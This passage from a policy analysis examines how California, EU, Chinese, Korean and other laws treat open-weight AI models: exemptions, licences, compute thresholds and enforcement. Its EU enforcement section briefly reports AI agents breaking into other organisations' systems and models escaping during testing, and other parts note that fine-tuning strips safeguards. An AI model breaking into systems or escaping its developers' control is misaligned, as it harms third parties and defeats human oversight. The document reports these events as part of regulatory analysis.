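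This exemption depends only on the licence, so it covers a large company that earns money from the software as well as a volunteer who doesn't. That is generous, but it probably does little harm to children's safety, because most children use devices from companies that still have to comply.

The same wording would be a mistake in a law on dangerous AI models. It would exempt a company for publishing under a permissive licence, the same decision that puts the model beyond anyone's control. Someone else can do age checks, but nobody further down the chain can test a model before its first release. Slater also opposes a general exemption from regulation for open projects, and argues that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls.

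### A licence that nobody can revoke

The second law, the California AI Transparency Act, requires markers that identify AI-generated images, video and audio. The 2024 version, SB 942, covered providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add a hidden marker. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

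A company that rents access to an image generator can do all of this, but one that publishes its generator under Apache 2.0 cannot, because that licence describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. Apache 2.0 also doesn't require anyone to keep a marker, so the developer would fail the first requirement before anyone had altered the model. If the developer tried to revoke the licence anyway, a user could cite its terms and keep using the model.

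The developer could switch to a licence that requires the marker. The model would then no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because people would not be free to modify it as they liked. A non-profit that restricted modification to satisfy California could also weaken its claim to the exemption for free software in Europe's product liability directive. The developer would have to satisfy both governments with one licence, even though neither government intended the conflict.

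AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, postponed the act's start from January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025) to August 2026. It also extended the rules to websites that offer the weights or source code of generative systems for download. From 2027, these hosts may not knowingly make available a system that does not add the required markers.

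Regulating the host is more practical than asking a developer to revoke a licence that has no provision for revocation. Hugging Face can remove a file from its own site, and it doesn't have to inspect every upload because the rule applies only if it acts "knowingly". The rule is still hard to apply to weights, because developers often add the marker with a separate program that runs after the model has produced an image. The weights alone may then produce unmarked images. Whether the system "adds" a marker depends on whether the user runs that program, and a user who wants unmarked images can leave it out.

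California could keep the purpose of the law without requiring what developers cannot do. It could limit the revocation duty to licences that allow revocation, require developers to supply a working marker with the weights, and make whoever runs the model for the public keep the marker switched on. Some people would still make unmarked images at home, but the 96-hour rule would not have stopped them either, since it required the provider to act only on changes it knew about.

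### Who gets a law repaired

Critics of SB 1047 and AB 1043 succeeded where they could explain why an open project could not obey a particular clause. It also helped if the legislature could fix the clause and keep the law's purpose. Limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control left closed models fully covered, and exempting Linux left the age check in place on most phones. Critics also objected to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but the ban was central to the bill, and Wiener kept it while softening the standard.

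Critics also need people who can read a bill closely and propose better wording while the legislature is still considering it. Slater calls the shortage of such people a capacity gap. Mozilla and Hugging Face could send a detailed letter to Sacramento, and the AI Alliance could draw on some of the largest companies in the industry. The volunteers who maintain a small Linux version or publish a fine-tuned image model rarely have a lawyer. They depend on larger organisations to notice problems, but those organisations may have other priorities. A company such as Meta gains little from fighting over a clause that only affects hobbyists.

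The gap grows as more states legislate. Because Colorado followed California on age checks, open projects didn't have to devise a second solution, but someone still had to argue their case in Colorado. SB 1047 would have given the open-source community a permanent seat on the board that oversaw the bill's thresholds, whereas SB 53 gives the community a chance to comment.

### California's next proposals

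Open developers will soon need that expertise again. In August 2026 OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November his administration published recommendations that go much further, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

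The state would set baseline safety standards to replace those that companies now write for themselves. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

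The independent tests would suit open models until release, but after that testers would have little to examine except at hosts and deployers. The shutdown order revives the argument of 2024. If it applied to every copy of a model, no open developer could obey it, and publishing a powerful model would become legally risky. SB 1047's final text offers a workable limit by covering only the copies a developer controls. The state could separately order cloud companies to shut down the copies they run. Private copies would keep running, so the state would still have to rely on tests before release for the most dangerous models.

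A less obvious risk is that the baseline standards could cover small developers. The governor's office describes them as rules that all AI companies must follow. Taken literally, that would remove the thresholds that now exempt nearly every open developer from these laws. A startup that fine-tunes a small model could then have to do the same kind of safety testing as OpenAI, without the staff for it. The legislature might well keep a threshold when it drafts a bill, but small developers would be unwise to assume it will.

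They may have little time to make their case. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

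## What does the European Union exempt, and what does it still require?

The European Union's AI Act covers models trained with a thousandth of the computing needed to bring a developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, so it reaches far more open developers. Unlike those laws, it exempts some open-source releases. Article 2(12) exempts certain AI systems, while Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt developers of certain general-purpose models from some duties. The conditions differ, so a developer may qualify for one exemption and not the other.

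### Systems and models

In the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot with its screen, instructions and filters. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or come under the transparency rules in Article 50. A hobbyist can publish an open-source program that sorts bird photographs by species without having to comply with the Act. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk, so the Act applies even if the program is open-source.

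The exemption is much narrower than it seems because it does not cover Article 50. That article requires developers of chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output. Most systems that people build on today's models do one or the other, so their developers still have these duties, though often no others.

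The exemption for models is even narrower, because it removes only some duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists providers' duties. A provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
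| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

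The two duties that remain for every model concern training data. Under the copyright policy, a developer must identify and respect notices from rights holders who refuse to let others mine their work. This duty applies wherever the model was trained, so a Chinese or American developer cannot avoid it by training at home (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8*, 2024). The Commission kept both duties because publishing a model's weights does not show authors whether the developer used their books.

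A model has systemic risk, roughly, if it is among the most advanced and could do serious harm on a large scale. Such models lose the exemption, which exists because anyone can inspect published weights, so the authorities have less need of a private file describing them. Inspection does not make a dangerous model less dangerous, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* reproduces the passage of the Act's preamble in which legislators called openness an insufficient reason to exempt these models. According to another recital, a developer may find it harder to comply once the weights are out. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts.

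### Which models count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it intends to apply these rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold around the time the guidelines came out. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that only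 transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation was used to train it.

When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. Under the Act, the upload puts the model on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, though the model itself can be free. A university group that publishes weights purely for research may therefore have no duties and need no exemption.

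The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add.

This way of avoiding the presumption suits open developers better than it should. The Commission says the required level of capability will change as models improve, so an open model six months behind the frontier might avoid the presumption even if its abilities would have caused widespread alarm a year earlier. The developer would still have to persuade the Commission, which could refuse.

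The counting rules also favour building capable open models by distillation, which means training them on another model's outputs. The developer must count the computing used to generate those outputs if they are not publicly accessible, but not the much larger amount used to train the other model. A distilled model can therefore be well under the threshold and nearly as capable as one far above it.

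### Which licences qualify

To qualify for the model exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and explain the architecture and how to use the model. The guidelines allow a licence to require credit to the author, or to require that people share altered versions on the same terms. They give these examples of terms that disqualify it:

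- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- extra conditions once a user passes a certain size;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Kimi K3 does not qualify for the exemption because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Ergo's threshold for hosts causes the same problem for Amazon. Meta's licences for several Llama models did not qualify either, because they required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. That condition is enough to disqualify a licence, even though few companies are that large.

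Olmo, released under Apache 2.0, qualifies for the exemption. It would still qualify if Ai2 had published much less, because the exemption doesn't require training code or detailed information about data, while the Open Source Initiative's definition requires both. The Commission also accepts safety terms that keep a model out of applications posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. The Initiative accepts no restrictions on what a model is used for. A developer could therefore forbid the use of its model in weapons and keep the European exemption, but it could no longer call the model open-source AI under the Initiative's definition.

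It is therefore unclear how far a general acceptable use policy can go. A short clause about weapons is probably allowed, but a long list that also forbids spam, gambling and embarrassing the developer probably isn't. It is less clear whether a developer may forbid people to remove safeguards. The purpose is safety, but the term restricts modification, which the Commission says must be unrestricted.

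A model can also lose the exemption if its provider charges for it. This includes charging for the weights, charging commercial users while academics use the model for free, and offering the model only on the provider's own website, where visitors must pay or see paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security and doesn't profit from it. But a company may sell optional support, or a premium version with more features, as long as the open model works without them. Mistral, the French developer, can therefore publish weights under Apache 2.0 and sell access to the same model. The product liability directive might still treat that release as commercial, so a company could be exempt under one European law and fully liable under the other.

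### When a modifier becomes a provider

People who fine-tune a model rarely become providers. They do so only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This rule applies only to outsiders; if the original developer keeps training its own model, the result still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

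If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | What the modifier knows | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations (Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5) | The figure | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The same model | No figure and no way to estimate it | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ operations, with systemic risk | The figure | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
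| The same model | No figure and no way to estimate it | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose a company fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 on legal documents using 10²² operations. That is about half a percent of the amount that would make it a provider, so it has no duties for the model, though it may have some for the product it builds. If it used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, it would be a provider, but it would have to document only its own changes and summarise only its own data. If it also published the result under a qualifying licence, most of the documentation requirements would no longer apply.

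If the company instead used 5 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have to add the computing that went into the existing weights, for a total of 10.8 × 10²⁴. That would take the model from below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ to just above it, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

Under the fallback figures, the same modification can fall above or below the threshold depending on what the modifier knows. A modifier that uses 10²³ operations on K2.5 is far below the threshold if it knows Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute, but three times above it if it knows nothing. This could happen with a model whose developer publishes little, because weights reveal the number of parameters but not the amount of training data. The developer can easily prevent this by stating one number, the model's training compute.

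A more serious weakness is that computing is a poor measure of the most important change to an open model, the removal of its safeguards. That takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk. But whoever removes them may be anonymous, and a fine would not restore them. In practice, the original developer has to allow for such changes before it releases the model, much as it would have had to under SB 1047.

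### A code for models that nobody can monitor

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

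Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to keep gathering information about a model after release, but they can choose how. Some methods, such as analysing records of use, work only for a company that runs its own model. A developer that publishes its weights can still collect users' reports, pay people who find faults, and watch software repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. It will learn less this way, but it can comply. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so it isn't at fault for failing to report what it could not have known.

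The chapter is stricter about what happens before release. Safeguards have to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and suit the way the developer distributes the model, so refusals alone do little to meet this requirement in an open release. Testers must also try to draw out a model's abilities as effectively as realistic attackers could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the Code's options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, though withdrawal and recall achieve little once the weights are published.

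Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They need not protect a model if an openly available one is more capable. This is the same reasoning as in the marginal-risk test, and it works well here because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one they could download. It works less well if the stolen model is less capable overall but better at something dangerous.

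Several companies that publish weights were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025, among them Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI has since set out how its practices follow the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The Code therefore had the support of Mistral and of companies for which open models are mostly a sideline. It did not have the support of the developers whose open models people were downloading most, though they still have to obey the Act.

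### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Many older open models are therefore not yet in breach. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order providers to restrict or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

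The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

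The copyright questions matter more to most open developers, because they concern duties that no licence removes. The monitoring question would be awkward for a company like Moonshot, but it isn't publicly known whether Moonshot received it. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

The Commission's public attention has been on closed models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according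 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, but the Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's life. If models still being tested are excluded, the Act applies more clearly to an openly released model than to a more powerful one that a company keeps for itself.

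The dispute also affects open developers directly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it must instead wait until a model is on the market, its tests of open models will come too late to do more than warn people. The Commission may also lack the staff to test many models in advance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit days before the powers took effect.

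The Commission has been preparing to enforce the rules since then. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and in October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would restart the five-year limit on fines each time the AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So far, the Commission has publicly disclosed only questions and warnings, and it has not announced a fine or a recall under these powers.

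### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, left the open-source exemption for models and the duties of their providers largely unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, stresses that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. The postponed duties apply to systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, which gives the open-source tool for screening job applicants more time to comply. Providers of systems that generate text or images also got more time to mark the output if the systems were on the market before August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

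The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider or group made both, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Some exceptions stay with national authorities. A closed developer with its own chatbot therefore deals mostly with the AI Office. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's open weights answers to national authorities for the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model's developer. The rules are the same throughout the Union, but authorities in 27 countries may interpret them differently, and that uncertainty mainly affects the companies that open models are supposed to help.

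### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, treats open source differently. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have the full set of duties, and people who only contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have none. An *open-source software steward* falls between the two. This is an organisation, such as a software foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it as a manufacturer would.

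A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with authorities that ask for help in reducing a risk. If it takes part in developing the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities can require it to correct problems but cannot fine it. A manufacturer that builds free software into a product must check that software with due care and tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds.

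The AI Act's exemption is all-or-nothing and depends on what the licence permits and whether anyone pays. The Cyber Resilience Act assigns duties according to the part an organisation plays, which seems the better design for ordinary open models. A non-profit such as Ai2 could reasonably keep an address for reports of dangerous behaviour, publish what it learns and warn the main hosts. The AI Act requires none of this from a developer that qualifies for the exemption, although it would take little effort and would help the companies that build on the model.

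A steward regime would not be enough for dangerous models. It relies on users installing fixes, which attackers won't do, and it has no equivalent of testing before release.

### Too narrow or too wide?

Open developers can fairly complain that the exemption saves them little work. To qualify, they must publish the weights and usable information about the model, so they have already written part of the documentation they are excused from. The remaining duties may be harder for a small group, which has to work out what is in a huge collection of web pages and which copyright holders' refusals it must respect. A company that publishes weights under a slightly restrictive licence gets no exemption, though outsiders may learn just as much about its model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made a similar complaint about the definition of open source in a draft of SB 1047.

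They are right about the size of the benefit, but that isn't a strong argument for a wider exemption. The copyright duties protect people who had no say in the developer's choice of licence, and a company that wants to charge large hosts, as Moonshot does, can usually afford to write some documentation. The complaint is stronger for a researcher who picks a non-commercial licence out of caution and so loses an exemption that a large company keeps by using Apache 2.0. Legislators could fix that by considering the provider's size as well as its licence.

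Critics object that the exemption deprives people of information they need. A firm that fine-tunes an exempt model to advise on drug doses has no right to the documentation that a closed supplier would owe it, yet it is responsible for the finished product. The firm can test the weights itself, which a closed supplier wouldn't allow, but it can't learn from tests whether the training data included any patients with kidney failure.

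The 10²⁵ threshold also does not reliably separate harmless models from dangerous ones, as Kimi K2.5 illustrates. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, but designation takes time, and the new duties start only when the Commission informs the provider. By then the weights may have been public for months. This gap comes from the threshold, not the exemption, since a closed model of the same size would also escape the safety duties. It is worse for open models because designating one late cannot recall weights that are already public.

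The exemption can make the remaining duties hard to enforce against developers outside the Union. A qualifying foreign developer still owes a copyright policy and a data summary, but it doesn't need a representative in Europe. If it ignores the AI Office's letters, the Office has no one in the Union to pursue, and hosts may keep offering the weights. Requiring every foreign developer to appoint a paid representative would be hard on volunteers, but they could easily provide a working contact address, so that the AI Office would at least know where to send its questions.

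## How do China and other countries treat open models?

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies, so European officials may struggle to enforce even the few duties that the open-source exemption leaves in place. The Chinese government has much more power over them. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means.

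That power matters in every country because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among them. It cites one count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, but the leading American companies keep their best models closed. *China* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families, open or closed, on several composite benchmarks. If Beijing stopped such releases, people elsewhere would have weaker open models to choose from, even if their own laws were permissive.

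### Offering a model to the Chinese public

China regulates chatbots and similar services mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to open and closed models alike and deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, not with testing for dangerous abilities.

The Measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The provider must keep politically forbidden content out of the answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities. An app that calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration. Since September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

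A company that only publishes weights is not offering such a service, so most of these duties fall on whoever builds a public product with the weights. If a firm in Shanghai runs a chatbot on downloaded weights, it must filter and label the answers. This division suits open models better than California's AI Transparency Act in its original form, which required developers to revoke licences even when those licences were irrevocable.

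However, most large Chinese developers do more than publish weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek also run chatbots in China, so they have a reason to train a model to avoid forbidden subjects before they release it. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A closed service could limit these refusals to its Chinese version, but people who download the weights in Brazil or Germany get the refusals too, unless they fine-tune the model to remove them.

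### Why Beijing has allowed open release

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years. In August, Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

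China has strong economic reasons to allow open release. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, shaped partly by American limits on chip sales. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American hardware, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Webster adds that open models win goodwill, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American rivals. Government support has played a substantial part in this, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, but it is not guaranteed to continue.

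Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to stop open releases once dissidents start using them, though some people expect it to. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who wanted to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Webster finds it more plausible that Beijing would stop open releases in response to a cyber threat to China itself. K3's hacking skills were modest by frontier standards, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are considerably better, so the lack of a ban on K3 is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a stronger model.

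### From reported talks to a draft rule

Reports that Beijing might restrict China's best models appeared before K3. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, described meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. According to anonymous sources in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, officials also discussed limiting foreigners' ability to download weights while still letting them use the models as services.

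Chinese legal experts had considered a broader system in May, at a roundtable that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to offer them only within China. The proposal was not government policy.

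On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48), was open for public comment until 15 November. In answers to reporters published the same day as the proposal, the Ministry of Commerce explained how the controls would apply to different ways of supplying a model abroad.

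| Way of supplying the technology abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API (a connection for other software), website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A light version that runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Within the controls, but eligible for an automatic licence |
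| A restricted model installed on other overseas servers | Within the controls; needs a licence |
| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The proposed controls are much milder on open release than the July reports suggested. Most would apply to closed technology that a Chinese company installs for a foreign customer. Publishing the same technology would be easier, and once it was public, the controls would no longer apply. This is odd from a security point of view, because a company usually knows who its customer is but cannot know who will download its weights. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since the government can oversee private transfers while keeping the benefits of open release.

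The exception for open source may not cover everything, though. The ministry wants to prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can find vulnerabilities and write malicious code even if its developer never built a separate tool for either. If officials decided that such a model contained prohibited technology, an automatic licence would not help, because no licence can permit a prohibited export. If they applied the rules only to specialised tools, companies could still export the strongest general models with little delay.

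An automatic licence would also not replace testing. Officials would learn that a release was coming and could intervene, but the ministry did not make approval depend on an evaluation of what the model can do without its safeguards. The draft rules control the movement of technology out of China, and a model's danger to people in China or elsewhere is only one of the reasons for them.

### A registration rule already in force

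One part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or give a foreign party control of its owner. The ministry can add other cases. If a model contains a listed technology, publishing its weights under a licence that lets people everywhere use them plausibly counts as licensing for use abroad.

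The registration form suits an ordinary sale better than an open release. Exporters use it to report the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected value of the export. A company that publishes a model for the whole world cannot list its future users or say what they will do with it, and the price is usually zero. The ministry could solve this by accepting "public release" as an answer, because at that stage it only needs to know which technology is leaving the country.

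On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement requires companies to register, not to get permission. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the account said that companies could keep commercialising their models "as usual", though this was a reassurance from state media, not a ruling by the ministry.

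Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the registration rule took effect. So the rule had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models near the frontier, although the final list could still be stricter than the draft.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies, but it has an exemption for open-source models, which the Korean law lacks. A foreign developer that publishes weights can therefore be subject to the Korean law, although most of the law's duties suit companies that offer a product or service.

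The Act divides AI businesses into those that develop and provide AI, and those that use someone else's AI in their own products or services. Suppose a company in Seoul builds a chatbot on Kimi K3. It must tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative AI. If it uses the model in a field the Act treats as high-impact, such as healthcare or hiring, it must also manage the risks and arrange human oversight. The company can do all this without Moonshot's help, though it might want more information about K3 than Moonshot has published.

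Moonshot's own obligations are less clear. The Act requires a business that provides generative AI, or products built on it, to label the output as AI-generated. If publishing weights counts as providing generative AI, Moonshot would have to label answers it never sees. The duty would make more sense if it applied to whoever runs the model for users, as it does in China.

The Act's safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California, and that meet further criteria. Developers have to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Developers of open models would have much the same difficulty with monitoring as under the EU's Code of Practice, but most of their models fall below the threshold.

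A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million users a day in South Korea. These thresholds work for a chatbot but can miss an open model, because a million Koreans could use products built on downloaded weights without the developer earning anything or knowing about it.

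Fines under the Act go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. For now, the Act gives foreign developers of open models little reason to change what they publish, even where it covers them.

The United Kingdom has tested open models more than most countries have, but it has done less to regulate them. When Özcan and colleagues compared governments in July 2025, the UK had no framework aimed at open-weight models. They expected an AI bill based partly on the EU's Act that year, but the government did not introduce one. AISI's assessments of K3 and K3.1 Pro give British officials evidence about a release, but officials can't use them to stop it.

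### What governments have agreed together

The United States and China have both agreed to a statement on open models. Ministers from the 21 economies of APEC, a forum for countries around the Pacific, met in Chengdu on 23 July. In the APEC (2026) ministerial statement, they encouraged governments to support open-source models and projects that use "strong security assurance through development and deployment". A forum on AI the next day repeated the sentence almost word for word.

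The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) presents the ministers' statement as an agreement on security. The statement is not binding, and the ministers did not define an open-source model or explain what strong security assurance would involve. They also acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI policy. A government could cite the statement to support mandatory tests, voluntary tests or a subsidy for open developers.

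Still, the American signature is a change from the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the 64 signatories of the summit's declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration also did not address the particular risks of advanced open models.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September Washington and Beijing also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. If an altered copy of a Chinese model attacked an American hospital, the two governments could use the channel to exchange information. It does not commit either government to test a model before release.

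China is meanwhile building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Ministry of Commerce promises easier exports for technology sharing and training among members. This might help members get restricted technology, but it would give them no special access to published weights, which non-members can also download.

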